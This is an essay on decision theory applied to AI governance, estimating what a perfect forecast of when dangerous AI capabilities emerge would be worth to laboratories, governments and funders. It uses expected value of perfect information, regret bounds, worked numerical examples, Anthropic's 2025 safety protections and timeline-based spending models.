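# The value of perfectly predicting when AI capabilities emerge

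## What it would mean to know exactly when an AI capability will appear

Companies that build large AI models have to decide how to protect a model before they know what it will be able to do. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, faced this choice in early 2025. Its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below the capability level at which the company had promised stronger protections against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the model had improved somewhat on test tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic thought future models would soon approach or cross that level. The company could start building the protections immediately or wait until tests showed they were needed.

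Anthropic started work on its protections at once. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons: the company wanted to have the protections ready before it might have to use them, and it expected to need several rounds of improvement to get them right. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. It also trained a second set of AI models to watch conversations and block dangerous answers, which takes extra computing power and sometimes stops harmless requests. When the next model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025, the company still had not determined whether it needed these protections, and said it might remove them later. OpenAI's new monitoring also takes extra computing power, with an overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

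A laboratory in this position can make two mistakes. It can build safeguards that its next model turns out not to need, which wastes engineers' time and computing power and annoys some customers. Or it can wait and find that the model does need them, in which case it must either hold back a finished product or release it with too little protection. A laboratory that knew for certain when the dangerous capability would appear could avoid both mistakes. Decision theorists call the value of such certainty the expected value of perfect information. It measures how much better, on average, someone does by choosing after the uncertainty is resolved rather than before, and no imperfect forecast of the same thing can be worth more. To estimate it, one must first define what is being forecast.

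### Emergent abilities and the rules that refer to them

Most of the discussion concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and pick up other skills in the process. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It measures size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and by the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites an accuracy of 1% for a model with six billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Someone who had seen only the two smaller models' results would have had little reason to expect 80% from the largest.

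Researchers disagree about how sudden such jumps are, since some look gradual under a more continuous measure of success. Wei and colleagues also found steady improvement underlying several of the jumps, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which the ability would appear.

AI developers now watch for capabilities such as helping a novice to make a weapon, breaking into computer systems and doing AI research. Researchers usually start testing for these with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks measure capabilities only roughly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, points out that the leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years, and that a high score can reflect test questions that leaked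 into the training data.

Developers set out how they will respond to the results in a safety framework, a published set of rules that ties safeguards to the capabilities their models show. Anthropic (2023) calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic used the first version of its policy to define levels of capability, set out the protections each would require, and promise to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy extensively in February 2026. By then, such frameworks had served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

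A promise to have protections ready "in time" requires some kind of forecast. Anthropic at first wanted its tests to leave enough margin for a model to grow sixfold after a test before reaching a dangerous level. In October 2024 it admitted that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, and that in one area of testing it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

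### Four things a prediction could contain

A perfect prediction could mean knowing which capability will appear, how much training compute it will take, what date it will arrive, or what will follow from it. People tend to use the word "when" for all four, but it is possible to know one without knowing the others.

Predicting exactly when a capability will appear requires a precise definition of it, which is harder to write than it sounds. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. After the February 2026 rewrite, readers noticed that this could mean either the pace at which AI capabilities as a whole improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the first. Researchers could become twice as productive well before overall progress doubled its speed, so an exact date for one reading could be badly wrong for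 the other. Broader definitions produce larger gaps. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Nobody may think to ask about some capabilities at all. Wei and colleagues note that models can perform many tasks that developers did not explicitly train them for, and that developers probably do not know the full range of these tasks.

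If a capability is well defined, training compute is a natural unit for forecasting when it will appear, because developers choose how much to use in advance. But the compute required depends on how the model is built, so a developer that knew the exact figure for its own planned model would still not know the figure for a rival's. On a benchmark of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 rose sharply above chance at about 2 × 10²² training operations, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³, roughly five times as many. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower the requirement, and write that the scale of emergence "is not an immutable property of the ability". They also describe a failure that experts misread. When GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suspected the model's design. Google's PaLM later passed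 the same test at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, without the design change they had proposed.

Knowing how much compute a capability requires gives a date only if you also know when somebody will pay for the training run, which depends on money, chips, electricity and corporate strategy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it enters widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between these dates vary enormously. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

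The consequences of a capability can remain uncertain even when the date it will appear is known. When preparing its protections, Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts and concluded that the relevant routes to a weapon require a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently contain bottlenecks. A model that helps with most of a route may therefore lead to many more attacks or to hardly any. In cybersecurity, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the same tool, so a laboratory could know to the day when its model will be able to find serious software flaws and still not know how much damage would follow. Decision theorists call certainty about one unknown while others remain "partial perfect information". A date alone is information of this kind, and it may be worth much less than "perfect prediction" suggests.

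### A date that moves when people act on it

Unlike an eclipse forecast, a forecast of when an AI capability will appear could change the date. The capability depends on people at a laboratory buying chips, gathering data and training a model, and those people read forecasts.

Suppose a laboratory plans to train a model that will have a dangerous capability in June, but its safeguards won't be ready until September. If a forecaster announces a date before September, the laboratory will postpone the training run, and the capability will arrive in December. If the forecaster announces September or later, the laboratory will see no reason to postpone, and the capability will arrive in June. Any date the forecaster announces will therefore be wrong, even if the forecaster knows everything about the laboratory and its plans.

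The forecaster can, however, truthfully say that the capability will arrive in June if the laboratory trains as planned and in December if it postpones. The laboratory can use this conditional forecast to choose. It needs a function T(a) that gives an arrival date for each action a it could take. A single announced date t can come true only if T(a(t)) = t, where a(t) is what people do after hearing t, and no t satisfies this in the invented case. With several laboratories, the function also has to cover how the others will respond, since a capability that one of them postpones may arrive elsewhere.

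Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether any particular policy would change that chance. They think this is part of why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, similarly recommends stating what will happen if nobody acts and showing several scenarios side by side. It also describes two ways in which a trusted forecast can go wrong. A gloomy forecast can cause panic or resignation and so help to bring about what it describes. A forecast can also fail because people acted on it, which means a warning that worked can look just like a false alarm in hindsight, and after a few such failures people stop trusting the source.

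Moore's Law is the best-known technological forecast to have changed its own outcome. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, describes how the prediction became a driving principle of the semiconductor industry and put engineers under pressure to deliver the breakthroughs that would keep it true. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted rate. The industry's trade association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments plan together. Mollick (2006) argues that foreign competition did much to make the industry treat the law as a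 fact, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about it was inevitable.

We can't tell how much of the progress the forecast caused, because there is no second chip industry that developed without it. But Moore's Law was accurate for decades partly because people worked to make it so, so its track record is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts already affect AI development in a similar way: optimistic ones attract money and talent and may speed it up, while pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment.

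### Who knows, and who decides

The effects of a prediction depend greatly on whether one actor holds it or everybody does. A laboratory that alone knew the date could schedule its safeguards around it without telling anyone, and could also use the secret to get ahead. Once the date is public, rivals, investors, legislators and criminals can all plan around it, which changes the actions on which the date depended. Belief matters as much as publication, because a published date that nobody takes seriously changes little. If everyone believes the date and knows that the others do, each has to plan for the others' reactions as well as for the capability.

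Laboratories come closest to having private predictions today. They hold the most informative evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as records of code changes and internal measures of productivity, and outsiders have to infer what they can. Sometimes a laboratory makes its expectations public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A document on its newest released model, dated the day before, stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The company had therefore relied on a forecast to make a formal safety determination.

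Ten days later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that fears of an imminent AI catastrophe were higher than ever. They attributed the alarm to a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work, and to similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Some people in the AI safety community had given up on a policy solution. Meanwhile, California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, and Representative Lori Trahan had updated a federal bill to cover catastrophic risks from AI that improves itself. These reactions illustrate how a widely shared expectation can lead some people to give up and others to legislate, which would push the outcome in opposite directions. The forecasts may not have caused the proposals, however, since the proposals must have taken time to draft.

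The people who might use a prediction also face different decisions. Developers choose how much compute to spend, which safeguards to build and when to release a model. The most useful fact for them is often the amount of compute at which their next model will cross a threshold. Governments write laws, set up testing bodies and prepare for emergencies. This work takes longer, and it depends on how bad the consequences could be as well as on the date. Funders decide which research to pay for, often years before it yields anything, so even an exact date is of little use to them if it leaves less time than the research needs. Two people with the same forecast can also reasonably act differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security against innovation differently.

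Defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, decide when to look for flaws and how fast to issue repairs, but not when AI becomes able to find those flaws. They need to know when attackers will get that capability, which may be long after it first exists inside a laboratory, or very soon after if someone steals the model.

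## How decision theory caps the value of a forecast

Decision theorists worked out how to value perfect information in the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer connected the value of information to what a person forgoes by choosing wrongly. In 1966, Ronald Howard of Stanford University imagined a clairvoyant who would reveal an unknown fact for a fee, and asked how much a sensible client would pay at most.

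*The Value of Information in War* gives a classic example. A day has a 10% chance of heavy rain, which will ruin a $500 suit unless its owner buys an umbrella. Going without one costs the owner $50 on average, so if an umbrella costs $20, the owner should buy it. With a perfect forecast, the owner would buy one only when rain was coming, which would cut the average cost from $20 to $2. The perfect forecast is therefore worth $18, and no weather forecast can be worth more to this person.

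In general, a decider has to choose an action a without knowing the state of the world, θ. The function u(a, θ) measures how good the result is, in money or any other unit. The expected value of perfect information, EVPI for short, is

EVPI = E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

E means the average over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and maxₐ means the best result any available action gives. In the term to the left of the minus sign, the decider learns θ before choosing, while in the term to the right, the decider has to pick a single action to cover all states. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental decisions, points out that the left-hand term is still an average because the decider has to value the clairvoyant's answer before hearing it.

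The decider's own action must not change the state θ, so for AI θ should be the conditional forecast T(a), not a single arrival date. Subtracting one average from the other also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the decider in good times and bad. For deciders in general, *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) defines EVPI as the most they would pay for the answer, which usually differs from the gain in expected utility.

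### Regret as an upper limit

An often easier way to get the same number is to calculate each action's expected regret. Regret is how far an action falls short of the best action for the state that turns out to hold. An owner who always buys an umbrella wastes $20 on the nine days in ten that stay dry, so the expected regret is $18. An owner who never buys one loses $500 on the one day in ten that it rains, when spending $20 would have prevented the loss, so the expected regret is 10% of $480, or $48. The EVPI is the smaller of the two expected regrets, $18.

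This always holds. The expected regret of an action a is

E[regret of a] = E[max_b u(b, θ)] − E[u(a, θ)]

where b runs over all the available actions. The term on the left of the minus sign is the same whichever a the decider picks. The action with the best average result is therefore also the one with the smallest expected regret, and that smallest regret is the EVPI. Boncompte Pons (2018) credits the proof to Szaniawski, who published it in 1967. Statisticians know the same quantity as Bayesian regret, a name that *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) uses alongside "value of perfect information".

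If EVPI is the smallest expected regret, then the expected regret of any action is at least as large. Estimating the expected regret of one sensible action is therefore enough to cap the value of a forecast. Suppose a ministry thinks that its present plan for AI is as good as anything it could do in half of the plausible cases, and at most $10 million worse than the best response in the other half. Perfect prediction is then worth at most $5 million to the ministry, even if it has never looked for the plan that does best on average. The ministry must still estimate the best it could do in each case, but an overestimate is acceptable because it only raises the limit.

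Mathematicians have looked for other shortcuts since at least 1960, according to *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026). Analysts with a computer model can use simulation instead. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes drawing many possible sets of facts at random, recording how much better the best action does than the planned one under each set, and averaging the results.

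### Why a noisy forecast cannot beat a perfect one

Real forecasts contain errors. A theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell, published in 1951 and extended in 1953, shows how to compare them with the truth. Signal B is a "garbling" of signal A if someone who had only A could produce B by adding random noise. Blackwell proved that A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A.

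A forecast that gives information only about an arrival date is a garbling, or randomly distorted version, of that date. Someone who knows that a capability will arrive in June could draw a month at random, with odds that match the forecaster's usual errors, act on that month, and do as well on average as the forecaster's clients. Acting on June instead would be at least as good. A perfect prediction of the date is therefore worth at least as much as any imperfect one, whatever the decision.

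Two imperfect forecasts usually can't be ranked this way. One forecaster may be good at identifying capabilities that will emerge within a year, and another at ruling out those more than five years away. Which is more useful depends on what the client has to decide.

Blackwell's theorem applies to a single decision-maker who draws the right conclusions from a signal. Between rivals, better information can leave everyone worse off. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) gives an example of a decision-maker who draws the wrong conclusions. A driver wants to change lanes, and a truck in the next lane brakes. A car hidden behind the truck moves into that lane 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck is braking. A driver who notices the braking but still assumes 15% will pull out and do worse on average than a driver who noticed nothing and stayed put. Similarly, a laboratory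 could use an accurate date badly if it ignored what the date implied about everything else.

Certainty about the date alone is worth no more than certainty about everything, because someone who knew everything could always ignore the rest. To calculate its value, the decider picks the best action for each possible date while averaging over whatever remains unknown:

value of knowing the date t = E[maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | t]] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

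This formula gives the expected value of partial perfect information, where the vertical bar means "given". *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on medical evidence, describes it as an upper limit on the value of any data about that one unknown. The limit does not cover a forecast that also contains information about how much harm a capability would do.

### What perfect prediction saves when a precaution has a price

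The decision Anthropic faced in early 2025 has the same structure as the umbrella problem. Suppose a laboratory can take a precaution that costs C and prevents all the harm from a dangerous capability. If the capability arrives without the precaution in place, the harm is D, which is larger than C. The probability that the capability arrives in the period is p.

Always taking the precaution costs C. Never taking it costs pD on average. A laboratory that acts as well as it can on present knowledge picks the cheaper of the two. One with a perfect prediction takes the precaution only when the capability is coming, which costs pC on average. The value of the prediction is the difference:

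EVPI = min(C, pD) − pC

Here are four invented cases, in millions of dollars, all with a precaution that costs 20.

| Damage D | Probability p | Always protect | Never protect | Protect only if the capability is coming | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 20 | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 20 | 500 | 1 | 19 |

If the damage would be 100, protection costs 20, and the chance of arrival is 5%, the laboratory does best to go unprotected. A perfect prediction would let it buy protection only when needed, saving 80 one time in twenty. If the chance is 60%, the laboratory protects itself anyway, and a perfect prediction would save it 20 in the four cases out of ten when protection turns out to be unnecessary.

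The prediction is worth most when p equals C/D, where the laboratory has no reason to prefer either option. It is then worth C(1 − C/D), which is 16 here. Whatever the value of C, this maximum never exceeds a quarter of D.

The damage in the bottom row is a hundred times larger than in the top row, but the EVPI rises only from 4 to 19, and even larger damage would not raise it further. With damage of 10,000, the laboratory should take the precaution without waiting for a forecast, so the damage is prevented either way. A perfect forecast would save only the 20 that the laboratory would otherwise spend unnecessarily 95% of the time. When the damage is very large and the precaution is cheap, a perfect forecast is therefore worth less than the precaution costs.

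The regret limit gives the same result more simply. A laboratory that always takes the precaution regrets it only when the capability does not arrive, so its expected regret is (1 − p)C, which does not depend on D. People who disagree widely about how bad an AI catastrophe would be can therefore agree on a cap for this decision if they roughly agree on what the precaution costs. If Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 worked as intended, knowing in advance whether the model needed them would have saved the company at most what they cost.

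Forecasts of dangerous capabilities can be worth a lot when the precautions are extremely expensive. Suppose the only effective precaution is to halt development, which costs 2,000, and the capability has a 20% chance of arriving and causing damage of 10,000. Always halting costs 2,000, and carrying on costs the same on average. Halting only when the danger is real costs 400 on average, so perfect prediction is worth 1,600. Nobody can halt development routinely, the way a laboratory can add security controls, so the decision depends on whether the capability is coming.

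An expensive option can also raise the value of a forecast when a cheaper one exists. In the bottom row, the precaution that costs 20 might stop only 90% of the damage, while a brief halt that costs 300 would stop all of it. Without a forecast, the laboratory would take the precaution, at an average cost of 70 including the remaining damage. With a perfect forecast, it would halt if the capability were coming and otherwise do nothing, at an average cost of 15. The EVPI would then be 55 instead of 19. A cap therefore holds only for the options included in the calculation, and leaving out a drastic but effective one can make it too low.

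### Uncertain probabilities and unknown severity

These calculations assume that the laboratory has a single figure for p, but few people would defend one for AI capabilities. If p could lie anywhere in a range, the EVPI can peak between the lowest and highest plausible probabilities, so calculating it only at those two points can understate the maximum. With damage of 100 and a probability between 5% and 60%, the larger of the two results is 8, but the table shows that the EVPI reaches 16 at 20%. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same problem in an applied example, where the extreme probabilities give at most £349 but the true maximum is £514.

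The value of a perfect forecast also depends on how the decider chooses when they have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A cautious decider might choose the option that does best under the least favourable probability in the range. For this decider, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* proves that perfect information can be worth more than the EVPI at any single probability in the range. In the precaution example, though, perfect prediction still cannot save this decider more than C, because they can always take the precaution instead.

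The severity of the damage is also uncertain, and knowing it can be worth more than knowing the date. Suppose the chance of arrival is 60%, as in the third row of the table, but the capability is equally likely to do damage of 200 or none at all. The average is still 100. A laboratory that learned only whether the capability was coming would gain 8, as before. One that learned only whether it was harmful would skip the precaution half the time and gain 10. A laboratory that learned both would gain 14, because it would take the precaution only in the 30% of cases where the capability was both coming and harmful. This is less than 18, the sum of the separate gains, because in some cases either forecast alone would show that the precaution was unnecessary.

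The date alone can also be worth nothing. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the capability does damage of 100, and otherwise it does none. Even if the laboratory is certain that the capability is coming, the expected damage is only 10, which does not justify spending 20 on protection, so it will go unprotected whatever the forecast date. Knowing the severity would be worth 4, and knowing both the severity and the date would be worth 4.8. In this case the date is useful only to someone who already knows that the capability is harmful.

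### When perfect prediction is worth exactly nothing

Information is valuable only if it changes what somebody does. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a model of air pollution, in which halving transport emissions prevents about 375 strokes a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 120 to 800. Suppose a policy with this effect is worth its cost only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. On present knowledge, the government should not adopt it. Learning that the true figure was 300 would not change that decision, so the information would have no value. If the government learned that the figure was 700, it would adopt the policy and gain the 200 prevented strokes above the break-even point.

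*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proves that the value of any signal, perfect or noisy, is the expected regret of sticking with the original action after receiving it. If no possible message would make a different action better, the signal has zero value, however informative it is.

A forecast has no value for a decision when one option is best in every state. In the precaution example, the laboratory would never take the precaution if it cost more than the damage it prevented, and could always take it if it were free. Similarly, if a laboratory wants to guard a model against theft whether a dangerous capability arrives in March or in November, knowing the month doesn't improve that decision.

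A forecast also has no value to a decision-maker who has only one option. *Appraising the value of evidence generation activities*, a study of HIV programmes, compared the health that planners could achieve with perfect and with current information at different budgets. The difference was small at low budgets, because planners could afford only late antiretroviral treatment and had to provide it evenly across regions. Knowing more about local conditions would hardly have changed what they did. A government with no legal power over AI developers may be in a similar position.

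A perfect forecast can also come too late to be useful. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, which concerns tests for toxic chemicals, defines the value of "immediate" perfect information as the value of an imaginary test that, unlike real ones, takes no time. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and the forecast comes two months before the capability does, the forecast is worthless for deciding whether to build that safeguard, though it may still help with a quicker one. The value of each extra month of warning depends on what a laboratory could do in that month.

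A forecast can also have zero value when different alternatives fail for different reasons. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) works through such cases for an animal that could observe its surroundings before acting. The animal gains nothing from observing if, for each alternative behaviour, either it never makes the observation that would call for that behaviour or the behaviour would not help it reproduce. People who plan for AI can likewise ask whether any plausible date would make them choose each alternative on their list, and whether it would then do any good.

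*Why shouldn't I collect more data?* (Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues, 2024) reports that value-of-information analyses in fields from conservation to fisheries often find that more data would not substantially improve decisions. *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016) describes one such analysis of North Sea herring. Biologists did not know whether the number of young fish levels off as the number of parents grows, or peaks and then declines. Settling the question permanently would be worth up to 240 million Norwegian crowns to the fishing industry, but it would raise the expected benefit from the fishery by only 1.6%, because the best policy under uncertainty was already nearly as good.

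A figure like this can support opposite conclusions. Research that settled the herring question for 10 million crowns would be an excellent purchase, but it would leave the industry only slightly better off overall. *Beyond expected values* uses the cap to argue that a risk-neutral decision-maker should act without taking the measurement if EVPI is low enough. Decisions about AI may not resemble decisions about herring, which people have fished for centuries and where the worst outcome is a poor catch.

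### People who are not already acting well

EVPI measures the gain to someone who already makes the best possible use of present knowledge. Many people don't, and they can gain more from a perfect forecast. In the bottom row of the table, the damage is 10,000 and the chance of arrival is 5%, so a laboratory that ignores the risk and takes no precaution loses 500 on average. If it receives a perfect forecast and believes it, it protects itself when the capability is coming, and its average cost falls to 1. The laboratory gains 499, although the EVPI is only 19.

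The regret calculation explains the difference. *The value of information*, a set of lecture notes from Linköping University, points out that the value of perfect information depends on the action the decider would otherwise have taken. This value equals the expected regret of that action, which is 19 for a laboratory that would have taken the precaution anyway and 499 for one that would have done nothing. EVPI is the figure for the best action, so it is the lowest.

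Excessive caution can also make a perfect forecast worth more than the EVPI. In the top row, where damage is 100 and the best course is to go unprotected, an overly cautious laboratory might take the precaution every time, at a cost of 20. A perfect forecast would save it 19 on average, while the EVPI is 4.

Of the 499 that the careless laboratory gains, it could have had 480 without any forecast, simply by taking the precaution. Health economists separate these two parts because hospitals often fail to use treatments that research has already shown to be worthwhile. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2005), in *The value of implementation and the value of information*, proposed a framework with four cases, in which both information and its use can be either at their current level or perfect. Applied to the careless laboratory, it gives these average costs:

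| | The laboratory goes on ignoring the risk | The laboratory acts as well as it can |
|---|---|---|
| Present knowledge | 500 | 20 |
| Perfect prediction | 500 | 1 |

Better use of present knowledge is worth 480 to this laboratory, and perfect prediction is worth another 19 once the laboratory acts well on what it knows. If the laboratory ignores the forecast as it ignored the risk, the prediction is worth nothing. Fenwick and colleagues accounted for this problem with a "realizable" EVPI, which counts only what research would achieve without a separate effort to get people to act on it. In *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, Heggie, Boyd and colleagues (2024) note that Fenwick's calculation at first assumes that information does not affect behaviour by itself. They consider this assumption unrealistic, and Fenwick and colleagues relax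 it in later checks.

For AI forecasts, this assumption may be the most important one. A precise date might shock a government into taking precautions it should have taken years before. Most of the benefit would then come from the shock, which a much worse forecast might also have produced. A well-publicised statement that there was a 5% chance of arrival would tell the careless laboratory nothing new, but the laboratory could gain 480 if the statement led it to take the precaution. But a government that had ignored years of warnings might also ignore an exact date. In this example, decision theory can put the gain anywhere from 0 to 499, and narrowing that range requires evidence about how people respond to forecasts.

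Responses can also be partial. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of imperfect implementation by whether people adopt a treatment late, slowly or never widely enough. Safeguards could fail in the same ways. For example, a developer might start work on them a year after the evidence justified it, or apply them to its main product and forget an older model that customers still use.

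### Why a prediction needs judgment about what is at stake

So far the decider has known u(a, θ), the result of each action in each state. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) ask what happens when the decider lacks this knowledge. They distinguish prediction, which reveals the state of the world, from judgment, which is working out how good or bad each action would be in that state. A bank that knows a card payment is fraudulent will refuse it, but if it is unsure, it also needs to know how costly it is to refuse an honest customer and how costly it is to let a thief through. It cannot learn those costs from any prediction about the payment.

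Their model has two states, a safe action that yields the same payoff in both, and a risky action that may yield more or less. In an invented example, the states are equally likely and the safe action yields 6. In each state the risky action yields either 10 or 0, with even odds, and the decider does not know which. The risky action is worth 5 on average, so the decider chooses the safe action and gets 6.

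Now suppose that a perfect prediction reveals the state. The risky action still yields 10 or 0 in that state with even odds, so the decider still takes the safe action and gets 6. If the decider also has the judgment to work out what the risky action yields in the revealed state, the average rises to 8, because half the time the risky action yields 10 and the rest of the time the decider takes the safe 6. Judgment without prediction gives an average of 7, because the decider knows what the risky action yields in both states but chooses it only if it yields 10 in both, which happens one time in four. The prediction is therefore worth 0 to a decider without judgment and 1 to a decider with it.

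Judgment takes time, and Agrawal and colleagues represent this as a discount on the eventual payoff. If working out one state costs 30% of the payoff, it isn't worth doing even after a perfect prediction, and the prediction is worthless. At 20% the prediction is worth 0.4. At 10% it is worth about 1.1, slightly more than when judgment is free. Without a prediction, the decider has to think about states that may never arise. A prediction saves that effort, and the saving matters less once thinking is cheap. Prediction and judgment are thus complements up to a point, each making the other more valuable, and become substitutes when judgment is easy enough for the decider to examine both states in advance. (The chapter's introduction puts this condition the other way round, but the proof supports this version.)

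The result of 0 depends on the decider having no idea how the two states differ. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017), an earlier draft of the same work, shows that prediction alone can help if the risky action is more likely to be right in one state than in the other. The laboratory in the precaution example met this condition because it knew that protection was worth having if the capability arrived and wasteful if it did not, so it needed only a date.

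Real laboratories know less. When Anthropic asked biosecurity experts how far a model's help would take someone towards a weapon, it was exercising judgment in this sense. Knowing exactly when the capability would emerge would not have answered that question, but it could have helped the company decide which questions to ask the experts first. A laboratory that expects five dangerous capabilities but knows that only one will arrive in the next two years can focus its experts on that one.

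## Numerical estimates of what better AI forecasts are worth

Researchers have tried twice to estimate the value of better AI forecasts. One estimate calculates how much more a charitable funder could achieve if it knew roughly when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will arrive. In the other, forecasters and experts estimated how much particular events would change their minds about the danger from AI. Neither covers laboratories or governments. Economists have made similar calculations about climate change since the 1990s, and their methods are more developed.

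### A funder who doesn't know how much time is left

A funder who wants AGI to go well can spend its money on safety work now, or invest it and spend more later. If it waits too long, AGI may arrive before the money is spent, but spending a lot at once makes each dollar less effective and leaves little if AGI takes decades. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool that calculates the best schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%.

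Two months later, Cook (2022) extended the tool in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to estimate the value of a better forecast. The model assumes a funder who is unsure which of two forecasts is right. The "short" forecast has a median of 2027, with half of its probability between 2025 and 2030. The "medium" forecast has a median of 2039, with half of its probability between 2030 and 2060. Cook found the best spending schedule for each forecast, then scored both schedules under both forecasts. The score is the probability that AGI goes well, discounted so that later successes count for less.

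| Spending schedule | Score if the short forecast is right | Score if the medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the short forecast | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for the medium forecast | 0.178 | 0.172 |

These scores assume that making AGI go well is moderately difficult, with a 10% chance of success if it had arrived in 2022.

A funder who had planned for the medium forecast and then learned that the short one was right could raise its score from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%. One who had planned for the short forecast and then learned that the medium one was right could raise its score from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. Cook's summary reverses these gains, giving 40% for switching to the short forecast and 20% for switching to the medium. The scores support the order given here, as does Cook's remark that people who are confident in short timelines have the most to gain from accurate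 ones.

### From a corrected mistake to a ceiling

Cook's percentages describe a funder who was almost certain and turned out to be wrong. Such a funder would pay almost nothing for a forecast beforehand, because it would expect the forecast to confirm what it already believed. EVPI instead averages the gain over both possibilities.

The regret limit turns Cook's four scores into a cap on that gain. Let p be the probability that the short forecast is right. A funder who follows the medium schedule regrets it only if the short forecast is right, and then falls 0.035 short of the best score. A funder who follows the short schedule regrets it only if the medium forecast is right, and then falls 0.045 short. Learning which forecast is right is therefore worth at most

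min(0.035p, 0.045(1 − p))

At even odds this comes to 0.0175. The medium schedule already scores 0.175 on average, so the knowledge could improve the result by at most 10%. The cap is highest when p is about 56%, where it reaches nearly 0.02, or 11% of what the funder could achieve without the knowledge. The true value is probably lower, because the funder could also choose a compromise schedule designed for both forecasts, which would do at least as well on average as either schedule in the table and so leave less to gain.

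Cook also ran a version for a community that allocates people and skills instead of money. Each year it can build capacity by training and hiring, or use it up on work that directly reduces the risk. If the short forecast is right, the short schedule scores 0.134 and the medium schedule 0.113. If the medium forecast is right, they score 0.148 and 0.217. A community that was wrongly certain of short timelines could therefore improve its score by nearly half by switching to the medium schedule, and Cook concludes that accurate timelines are worth more in this version than in the one with money.

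But the cap is lower for a community that knows it is unsure. At even odds, it is 0.0105 on an average score of 0.165, or about 6%. Following the medium schedule lowers this community's score only slightly if the short forecast turns out to be right, so it can follow that schedule and do nearly as well as if it knew which forecast was right.

Forecasts usually shift opinions only a little, and Cook found that small shifts are worth very little. When the funder's probability for the short forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, its score hardly improved, and even a move from 40% to 60% added very little. The best schedule at 50% is still nearly the best at 55%, so a funder who doesn't update loses almost nothing. In the version with money, however, a small rise in this probability can sometimes make it best to spend much earlier.

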